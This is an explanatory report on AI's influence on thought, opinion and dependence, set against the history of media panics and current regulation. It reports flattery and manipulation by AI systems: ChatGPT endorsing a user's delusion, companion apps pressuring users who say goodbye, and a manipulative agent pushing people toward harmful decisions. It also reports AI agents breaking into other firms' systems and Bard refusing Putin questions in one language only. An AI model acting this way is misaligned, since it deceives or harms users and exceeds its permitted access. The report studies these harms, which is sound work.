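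Similar work doesn't necessarily mean less thought. As Lee and colleagues point out, someone who submits an AI's text unchanged may have considered it carefully and decided it was good. Similarity is also an advantage for an employer who wants every customer to get the same correct answer.

AI may also affect how people speak. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2024 study by Yakura and others which found that spoken language was shifting towards words that LLMs favour, such as "delve". People can pick up these words from articles and colleagues without using a chatbot. But they can do so without changing their opinions, and vocabulary went in and out of fashion long before AI.

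It is much less clear whether opinions follow. One condition for this is partly met, since most of the larger models lean slightly left on average, according to research reviewed by Ghosh and colleagues. But the same model can be more right-wing on immigration and more left-wing on abortion, and models differ from one another. Answers can also depend on the language used. Google's Bard chatbot, now called Gemini, declined questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but answered them in English, so it would not have drawn Russian and English speakers towards the same view.

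Sycophancy has the opposite effect, since agreeable chatbots made attitudes more extreme in Rathje's experiments. The evidence so far suggests that AI makes people more alike in their phrasing and in ideas they have no stake in, but less alike on political questions where they already have a view. A proper test would compare the spread of opinions among heavy users and similar non-users, because the average would miss both effects.

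### Delusions and other severe cases

Some people have come to believe extraordinary things during long conversations with a chatbot. *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral*, a New York Times article from August 2025, describes a Canadian man who became convinced during three weeks of discussing mathematics with ChatGPT that he had made a discovery of world importance. He repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether the discovery was real, and it assured him that it was. He lost faith in the idea after another chatbot, Google's Gemini, told him it was very unlikely to be true.

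Transcripts like his show that a chatbot can endorse and elaborate a delusion, but they can't show whether the delusion would have developed anyway. A person who is becoming manic may sleep little, develop grand theories and talk about them for hours to anyone who will listen, and a chatbot is always available to respond. Long conversations could therefore be a symptom of the illness, a cause of it, or both. Journalists also hear about the people who became ill, but seldom about those who had the same kind of conversation and were fine.

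Many people would develop psychosis soon after using ChatGPT even if it played no part in their illness. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, according to figures cited by Contractor and Reyes. If 25 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic illness each year whether or not they use AI, there would be 225,000 new cases a year among 900 million people, many of them in people who had recently been talking to ChatGPT. To find out whether chatbots add to that number, researchers would need to compare how often psychotic illness begins in users and in similar people who don't use chatbots. A company could also test whether fewer users show signs of crisis after it makes a model less agreeable, ideally by giving the new version to a random half of them first.

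*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) estimated that about 0.07% of users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Among 900 million users, those rates would amount to about 630,000 and 1.35 million people every week.

These figures count people who seemed unwell while using ChatGPT, whether or not ChatGPT was the cause. They are also very sensitive to errors. If the method wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, those errors would amount to about 0.05% of users, most of the total. The method would also miss anyone whose delusion sounded reasonable in writing. OpenAI has an interest in a low number, and outsiders cannot check it without access to the conversations.

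In Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude (January 2026), Sharma and colleagues looked for a wider range of problems, which they called disempowerment. They counted a conversation as potentially disempowering if it could lead a person to false beliefs, judgements that were not really their own, or actions at odds with their values. Distorted beliefs were the most common severe problem, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations.

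The study measured potential because the researchers could see the conversation but not what the person did next. A user whom Claude encouraged in a false belief may have later reconsidered, or may have acted on it without telling Claude. An AI system classified the 1.5 million conversations because there were too many for people to read, and it may have mistaken some fiction or role-play for real belief. The study's rate also counts conversations rather than people. If the severe conversations came from a small number of people who returned every day, fewer people would be affected than the figure suggests, but each of them much more deeply.

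## Were earlier fears of mind control through media justified?

Most earlier fears of mind control through media were exaggerated, but some media influence was real. Advertisers never learned to plant commands in people's minds without their noticing, and nobody has shown that Cambridge Analytica's personality profiles decided an election. But Fox News did measurably change how some Americans voted. Sceptics draw on this history when they call the worry about AI a media panic, meaning public alarm about a new medium that later evidence shows was exaggerated.

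### Subliminal advertising and brainwashing

In 1957 James Vicary, an American market researcher, announced that he had sold more popcorn and Coca-Cola to cinema audiences by showing them messages too brief to notice. According to Discover's *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?*, he said he had tested this on 45,699 people by flashing the words "eat popcorn" and "drink Coca-Cola" on the screen for 1/3,000 of a second every five seconds during the film *Picnic*. First Things' *Eat Popcorn* states that he reported sales increases of 57.5% for popcorn and 18.1% for Coca-Cola but never revealed how he had controlled the experiment. Without that information, nobody could tell whether the messages or something else, such as hot weather, had increased sales.

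In January 1958 Vicary demonstrated his method to an audience that included members of Congress. He gave up his claim four years later. Scientific American reports that he confessed to faking the study, while Discover quotes him as saying only that his data were "too small to be meaningful".

Subliminal messages can have a slight effect. In some laboratory experiments, thirsty people chose drinks a little more often after researchers had flashed drink-related words at them. But the effect lasted minutes or hours, and the words strengthened a desire people already had. When Trappey pooled 23 studies of subliminal advertising in 1996, he found little or no effect on consumers' choices.

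The fear of brainwashing began with real events. During the Korean War, some American prisoners signed false confessions or praised their captors, and 21 refused to go home when the war ended. Many Americans concluded that the Chinese communists had found a technique for rewriting people's minds. The CIA spent years looking for a similar technique in a secret programme called MKUltra, which included giving people LSD without their knowledge.

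The evidence for a brainwashing technique was thin. The psychiatrist Robert Lifton based his influential account of "thought reform" on interviews with 40 people, 15 of them Chinese refugees, and had no comparison group. Thousands of other American prisoners went home. Hunger, isolation and threats can make people sign almost anything without changing what they believe. Critics of new religious movements later used brainwashing to explain why people joined them, but in 1987 the American Psychological Association rejected a report that made this argument, saying the report lacked scientific rigour.

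### Cambridge Analytica and filter bubbles

In 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. The firm had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. It boasted that it could work out voters' personalities from their data and send each voter the message most likely to sway them.

Cambridge Analytica did misuse data, but there is little evidence that it had power over voters. Trump's aides called the firm's role modest, and the firm said it had not used personality profiles in his campaign. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, suggest that stories about Cambridge Analytica are a likely source of today's fear of personalised AI propaganda. They cite American experiments in which matching a message to more than a few of a person's traits brought diminishing returns. This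 fits the chatbot experiments, in which personal information made little difference.

Critics of Vicary and Cambridge Analytica became frightened because they believed the sales pitches. Lee Vinsel calls this criti-hype, and recognizing it is probably the most useful lesson from the two cases.

The activist Eli Pariser popularised the term "filter bubble" in a 2011 book, which warned that search engines and social media would learn what people liked and stop showing them anything else. A 2022 review of the research for the Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford found no support for this idea. It also found that echo chambers, in which people hear only from their own side, were much less common than most people assume.

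The evidence on filter bubbles is more mixed than that on subliminal advertising. A 2016 study by Flaxman and colleagues linked social media and search engines to more contact with opposing views, but also to a wider political gap between the news that different people read. A 2025 review of 129 studies of echo chambers found conflicting results, partly because researchers used different methods and definitions. Research has therefore discredited the idea that people are sealed inside a bubble, but personalised media may still divide them somewhat.

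### Why panics about technology recur

In 1941 Mary Preston, an American paediatrician, reported on hundreds of children who followed crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. She judged that more than half were severely addicted, and compared them to alcoholics. Many parents today would be happy for their children to listen to radio plays instead of using their phones. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) uses Preston's study to introduce a recurring pattern of panic over radio, comic books, television, video games and social media. Orben, a psychologist, names the pattern after Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to roll a boulder uphill for ever.

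The cycle starts when a new technology spreads quickly, especially among children. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million by 1940. People tend to assume that a technology affects everyone in the same powerful way, and they link it to a change in society that already troubles them, such as teenage violence. Editors, politicians and religious leaders then speak out, and the threat seems more severe.

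Politicians benefit from joining panics about media because they can defend children and stand up to an industry without tackling harder problems such as inequality. In the 1950s the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and Senator Estes Kefauver became well known by investigating them. New rules restricted what comics could contain, but teenagers did not stop being violent. In more recent panics, politicians have also turned to scientists, funding research meant to calm the public or guide government policy.

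Scientists have no general theory of how media affect people, so they start almost from the beginning with each new technology. They first ask whether the technology as a whole harms children in general. They ask only later which children it affects, what those children are watching or playing, and whether unhappy children are simply more drawn to it. This takes years, and before the research can guide policy, a newer technology has usually caught the public's attention and the cycle starts again.

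Orben's account explains why people would be alarmed about AI even if it were safe. But it can't show that AI is safe, because a dangerous technology would set off much the same cycle. She also doesn't claim that research disproved all the earlier fears. In her account, people usually stop worrying about a technology because a newer one has arrived, so a list of past "false alarms" will include some fears that nobody ever confirmed or ruled out.

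Orben also expects that someone will eventually invent a technology that really is harmful. She uses David Collingridge's work on controlling technology to explain why waiting for proof is risky. By the time people can see the harm, they may have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Research on AI has partly repeated this pattern. One of the best-known early studies examined what ChatGPT does to the brain, while later experiments distinguished people who asked for answers from people who asked for hints. Researchers studying persuasion wasted less effort, because political scientists already knew how to measure changes in opinion and could compare chatbots with campaign advertisements.

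### What today's sceptics argue

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) call fears about AI and misinformation "overblown" and place them in a long line of moral panics. They consider whether AI might make misinformation worse by producing more of it, making it more convincing, or tailoring it to each reader.

They argue that demand limits how much misinformation people consume, since the internet already holds far more of it than anyone reads, and more false articles written by AI would not give people more time to read. Most people see very little misinformation, and a small group of strong partisans and people who distrust institutions seeks it out.

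The researchers point out that Photoshop has long made it possible to fake a convincing picture, yet people who spread falsehoods often use a real photograph out of context. AI can also help reliable journalists. People see so much more reliable news than misinformation that, the researchers estimate, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news for misinformation to outweigh it.

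They argue that the cost of reaching people with tailored messages matters more than the cost of writing them. They also said in 2023 that language models held no direct information about their users, but Simon and Altay acknowledge in their later paper that ChatGPT and Gemini can now remember a user's preferences.

Before the 2024 elections, commentators predicted an AI catastrophe. In the later paper, Simon and Altay conclude that it did not happen, and that older problems, such as politicians willing to lie, mattered far more. They also draw on decades of research showing that votes are hard to change. Candidates, parties and others spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 American election cycle. Yet when Kalla and Broockman combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in general elections, they found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. In another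 experiment, about 1.7 million voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with only small effects on whether they voted.

Some sceptics who take other dangers from AI seriously doubt hyper-persuasion, the idea that an AI could talk almost anyone into almost anything, because people are not very good at manipulating one another and AI mostly uses the same tactics. For example, getting someone to agree to a small request before making a larger one explains only 2% or 3% of the variation in whether people comply. Flattery makes people like the flatterer but often gets the flatterer nothing else. The most manipulative people also don't seem to be unusually intelligent.

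Pressure from a group is more powerful. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants said which lines were the same length after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the actors about a third of the time, but only 5% to 10% of the time if one other person disagreed with the group. This suggests that involving a second person who is willing to disagree is an easy safeguard for important decisions.

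These sceptics conclude that hyper-persuasion is not a serious threat for now, but they are much less confident about people who depend on an AI companion for months. In a 981-person trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, participants who used a chatbot more tended to end up lonelier and more dependent on it. They chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse. There seems to be no research on whether friends and family can help a dependent user stop depending on the chatbot.

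### How Fox News changed votes

The strongest evidence against the claim that media hardly change votes comes from cable television. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) used the uneven spread of Fox News, a conservative channel, across the United States. The channel launched in October 1996, and by the November 2000 presidential election cable companies in about 20% of towns had added it. Among towns similar in population, income and other characteristics, earlier voting did not predict which ones got the channel, so the researchers could compare how voting changed between 1996 and 2000 in towns with Fox News and similar towns without it.

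Across 9,256 towns, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more where Fox News was available. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that the channel persuaded between 3% and 28% of its viewers who were not already Republican voters to vote Republican, depending on how they counted the audience.

A small change in a town's vote can reflect a larger change among viewers. Suppose that 10% of a town's voters watch the channel, and half of those would otherwise have voted Democrat. If the channel wins over one in ten of that half, the Republican share rises by half a point:

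0.10 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.005

Half a point can decide a close election. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

People choose what to watch, so comparing viewers with non-viewers would mostly show that conservatives like conservative television. DellaVigna and Kaplan avoided this problem by comparing whole towns. Their result is compatible with the research on advertisements, because watching a channel for hours every week differs from seeing an advertisement that interrupts something else. But the result makes it risky to treat the failure of advertisements as evidence about chatbots, which people also consult by choice and often every day.

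### What carries over to chatbots

Past false alarms are a reason to doubt the next one, but how much doubt they justify depends on the other evidence. Suppose that one in ten past alarms about media proved justified, so that the odds for a new alarm start at 1 to 9. Suppose also that the results of the chatbot experiments are five times as likely if the worry is justified as if it is not. The odds then rise to 5 to 9:

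5 ÷ (5 + 9) = 0.36

A fear that began with a 10% chance of being justified now has a 36% chance. Both starting figures are invented, and the first, the 10%, depends on which earlier alarms are counted. It would be close to zero if they were only subliminal advertising, brainwashing and Cambridge Analytica, and higher if they included partisan television.

Fears about AI share several weaknesses of the old fears. Companies still exaggerate how well their products read people, and people still assume that others are more gullible than they are. The argument about limited attention applies to AI-written articles and faked videos as it did to earlier propaganda, because people have to see them to be influenced. Simon, Altay and Mercier were writing about this kind of content and set aside chatbots that form relationships with people as "entirely speculative". That was reasonable in 2023 but leaves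 out much of what people worry about now.

Unlike Vicary's cinema messages, chatbots have repeatedly been shown to persuade people in independent experiments with control groups. The evidence is also changing quickly. *Lies, damned lies, and language statistics*, a review published in April 2026, judged AI models about as persuasive as untrained people, but experiments that ended the following month found that the models could beat champion debaters in typed conversation.

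Chatbots also reply to what people say, so unlike billboards, they can answer an objection or respond when someone tries to leave. Lachman contrasts them with billboards and used-car salesmen, whose profit motive is obvious and which people can walk away from. De Freitas and colleagues found that popular AI companion apps answered nearly four in ten goodbyes with emotional pressure, such as guilt or hints that the user would miss something. In their experiments, these tactics kept people chatting up to 14 times as long after saying goodbye, often out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. This shows that the apps can hold people's attention, but not that they can change people's beliefs.

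Past experience with media is a weaker guide to the effects of prolonged AI use. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that people may spend a lot of time with AI companions and assistants, which would create new opportunities for manipulation. Simon and Altay reply that even romantic partners rarely change each other's politics much. But people tend to choose partners who already agree with them, so there is little to change. A person who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar tax proposal may have no opinion on it yet, which could leave more room for influence.

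Simon and Altay also accept that an AI company might manipulate its own users, though they expect that people would notice all but the subtlest attempts and that a backlash would follow. Cambridge Analytica had to reach voters through other companies' platforms, whereas the owner of a popular chatbot already has their attention.

Chatbots cannot starve people or lock them up, so most of the brainwashing story does not apply to them. The part about isolation may partly apply. Someone who spends every evening with a companion that always agrees has no one in the conversation to offer a different view, as the dissenter did in Asch's experiments. They can still ask another person or even another chatbot. The Canadian man who believed he had made a mathematical discovery did the latter.

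## Have lawmakers, companies and other institutions taken the worry seriously?

Lawmakers have acted on two forms of the worry, deliberate manipulation and emotional dependence on chatbots, but have done far less about people losing thinking skills or coming to think alike. The European Union bans some manipulative AI, and China and California regulate AI companions. In 2025 Google DeepMind added manipulation to its list of severe dangers to watch for, while OpenAI removed persuasion from its own list.

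A law shows that officials found a worry credible, or at least popular, but it doesn't show that the worry is correct. Politicians have joined media panics before because they had little to lose. Enforcing a law against a powerful industry is better evidence that they take a worry seriously.

### What the European Union bans

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has applied since 2 February 2025. Its text, which a law firm reproduces in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, bans selling, supplying or using an AI system that meets four conditions:

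1. It uses subliminal techniques, which people cannot consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
3. As a result, they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. That decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

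A system that meets only three of these conditions remains legal, because the European Commission's guidelines require all of them to be met, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The Commission adopted the guidelines in February 2025, and they are not binding, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*.

The European Commission's first draft of the EU AI Act covered only subliminal techniques, similar to the hidden messages James Vicary claimed to have flashed on cinema screens. It missed chatbots, because users can see their words. The European Parliament's amendments led to the addition of manipulative and deceptive techniques, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate anyone.

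In the table below, the first two cases come from the Commission's guidelines. The other two apply the same conditions to experiments on persuasion.

| Case | Banned technique? | Distorted decision? | Significant harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A well-being chatbot exploits users' weaknesses and gets them to exercise without rest or water | Yes | Yes | Yes, such as a heart attack |
| A therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking | Yes | Yes | No |
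| A chatbot secretly steers a shopper to a fitness tracker that will exceed their budget | Probably | Probably | Probably not |
| A chatbot argues openly about immigration and gets some facts wrong | Doubtful | Doubtful | Hard to show |

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans manipulation by AI only when it also causes, or is likely to cause, a harmful outcome. The ban therefore gives little help to someone who objects to being manipulated at all, whatever the result. It also doesn't address fading skills, because a student who lets a chatbot write her essays has not been tricked into a harmful decision.

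On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office and national authorities gained the power to enforce the ban, as IBTimes UK's *Chatbots Must Now Confess They're AI and Deepfakes Need Labels* reports. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. By early November 2026, no authority seems to have announced a case under Article 5(1)(a).

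*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes the first test as a case about lab incidents, not manipulation. The AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents hacked other firms, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Three months is a short time to build a manipulation case, so the absence of one doesn't prove that regulators lack interest. But they may find other laws easier to use. Italy's data protection authority relied on privacy law when it fined the maker of Replika, a companion app, €5 million in 2025.

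### Companion chatbots in China and California

China's rules on human-like AI, in force since 15 July 2026, deal with flattery and attachment much more directly. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (Guo, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, lists six banned activities. One is pandering to users excessively, or making them emotionally dependent, in ways that damage their real relationships. Another is emotionally manipulating users into unreasonable decisions.

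Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that services must show a reminder to people who have used them for more than two hours without a break, and pop-up messages to people who seem dependent. According to *Yapay zekada yeni tehlike*, in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, companies may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, or make it hard for anyone to end a conversation. The rule about ending conversations addresses the emotional pressure that popular companion apps often put on users who say goodbye.

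The rules cover only services that offer "sustained emotional interaction". They exclude customer service, education, research and help with work, so they do not apply when a voter asks an ordinary chatbot about a tax proposal.

Xinhua connects the rules with a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, over 20% of whom said they only wanted to chat with AI, not real people. The big platforms Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao suspended their AI agent features shortly before the rules took effect. Segye Ilbo's *‘AI 연인’과 사랑에 빠진 中 청년들…정부가 강제 이별시킨다*, a South Korean report that draws on Bloomberg, describes posts by users who were crying every day after losing relationships built over years. Their distress supports the officials' belief that people were becoming dependent, but it also shows that a rule against dependence can hurt the people it is meant to protect.

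Fear of fines probably does not explain the suspensions, because the fines are trivial for companies of this size. They run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan (under $30,000) for serious harm to life or health. Officials can also close a service or stop it from registering new users, which would cost a company far more.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026 and is narrower. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and must have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know are minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

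The California law followed news of teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, and it deals mainly with the most serious harms of becoming attached to a chatbot. An earlier version of the bill would also have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique used in slot machines to keep people playing. Legislators removed that part, and the final law does not restrict flattery or political persuasion.

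Governments have mostly left schools to deal with the fear that using AI will erode thinking skills, but in 2025 China's education ministry told primary schools not to let pupils use open-ended AI writing tools on their own.

### Freedom of thought and the Pope's warning

In November 2025 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, meaning devices that record or change activity in the brain and nerves. The recommendation, which is not binding, urges governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought. Chatbots don't need such devices to influence people, so the recommendation shows official concern about a related problem more than about chatbots themselves.

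Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights already protects freedom of thought. Governments may never limit this right, though they may limit speech in some circumstances. In 2021 Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, proposed that the right protects people from having to reveal their thoughts, being punished for them, or having them impermissibly altered. He added that governments should provide conditions in which people can think freely.

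A ban on "impermissibly" altering thoughts could cover a manipulative chatbot. But teachers and preachers alter thoughts too, so the right doesn't settle much without a definition of "impermissibly". The treaty binds governments, not companies, so a person could use it mainly to demand that a government protect them.

Pope Leo XIV raised a broader worry than any of these laws addresses. In his January 2026 message for World Communications Day, he warned that people who avoid thinking for themselves may weaken their mental and emotional abilities. He also wrote that overly affectionate chatbots can shape people's feelings, that LLMs are good at covert persuasion, and that a few companies control systems that can subtly influence behaviour.

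The Pope could speak this broadly because he did not have to define an offence or prove one. The Catholic Church also has a stake here, since people may ask a chatbot questions they once asked a priest. But his view was in line with public opinion, at least in the United States, where most adults want AI to play no part in advising people about their faith.

### Why OpenAI and Google DeepMind went opposite ways

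In 2023 OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework, a policy for testing its models for severe dangers. The framework tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and models' ability to act on their own. A model would reach the highest level of persuasion risk if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Under the new version, the company tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of its risks needed solutions across society. The company said it would address them through its rules for how models behave, limits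 on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse.

OpenAI did not specify which criteria persuasion failed. It probably met the requirement that a risk be measurable, because the company had already tested GPT-4o and rated its persuasion risk as medium. It more likely failed the requirements that harm be severe and immediate. A slow change in what millions of people believe may cause no countable deaths, and nobody feels it at once. These criteria would exclude most gradual influence however much damage it did, so the removal of persuasion is not evidence that such influence is harmless.

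A critic told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI was wrong to downgrade deception as a risk when LLMs were becoming more persuasive. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI defended the decision, arguing that persuasion is hard to test before a model's release and more ambiguous than a danger such as chemical weapons. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion among the subjects it would research for possible tracking later.

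Google DeepMind made the opposite decision five months later. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a new warning level for harmful manipulation. A model would reach it if people could misuse the model to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. Ordinary flattery would not meet this very high threshold. The company said the change built on its own research into how AI manipulates people.

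OpenAI has since partly changed course, at least on paper. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal obligations in Europe and California. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four major risks. The AI Act requires makers of the most advanced models to address this risk, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). But OpenAI sets out three levels of danger for cyberattacks and none for manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory" and still thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

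In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, after its models had broken into another company's systems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* mentions no plan to restore persuasion to the framework. In October OpenAI revised its rules for model behaviour and made human agency one of five core values, meaning that models should help users make their own decisions. The company admitted that its models do not yet fully follow the new rules, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Google DeepMind has kept its manipulation category. In April 2026 it added earlier warning levels for less extreme risks "in certain domains", but its announcement does not name the domains.

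The research supports parts of both positions. Experiments can measure how persuasive a model is before release, but they need human participants, because automatic checks for manipulative language barely predicted whether people changed their minds. Monitoring can catch a network of fake accounts but is much less likely to catch a slant in a model's answers to ordinary users, since a company can see what people type but not what they later believe.

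### Objections to regulating influence

Most Americans favour strict regulation of AI, but rules about influence are unusually hard to write. Companies can't be sure what words such as "appreciably", "significant" and "excessively" cover, so a cautious company may remove a harmless feature. The suspensions in China may be an example. Clearer rules, such as a reminder after two hours, are easier to follow but only loosely related to the harm, since a lonely man could receive the reminder every evening and keep talking.

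It is also hard to prove that a chatbot caused a particular decision. In the hidden-aim experiment by Sabour and colleagues, the manipulative agent raised the share of harmful switches in emotional situations from 12.8% to 42.3%. If the manipulation put off nobody who would have switched anyway, it caused about 70% of the switches:

(0.423 - 0.128) ÷ 0.423 = 0.70

Now suppose that a political chatbot raises support for a policy from 40% to 53%, a change as large as the one in the immigration experiment:

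(0.53 - 0.40) ÷ 0.53 = 0.25

Many civil courts ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. On these figures, a person who switched after talking to the manipulative agent could meet that test, but a supporter of the policy could not, because three in four supporters would have supported it without the chatbot. Article 5(1)(a) partly avoids this problem by covering effects on "a group of persons", which might let a regulator rely on an experiment. The regulator would still have to show significant harm, and holding a different opinion about immigration is not a harm.

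The most serious objection to rules against AI influence is that they can end up restricting speech. People have a right to try to persuade one another, and a chatbot that argues for free buses does the same thing as a pamphlet. American courts have not settled how far the constitutional protection of speech extends to chatbots. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the output of the companion app Character.AI as protected speech.

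Governments also want people to hold certain opinions. The Chinese rules that forbid excessive flattery also forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. In the United States, a July 2025 order by President Trump told federal agencies to buy only LLMs that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order responds to the fear that a chatbot's owner will give it a political slant, but it leaves officials to judge what counts as neutral.

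Requiring companies to disclose a chatbot's purpose would interfere less with speech than banning what it says. Since August 2026 the EU has required chatbots to identify themselves as AI, but experiments suggest that warning people about a chatbot's political aim protects them far better. Neither the EU rule nor California's law on companion chatbots requires such a warning.
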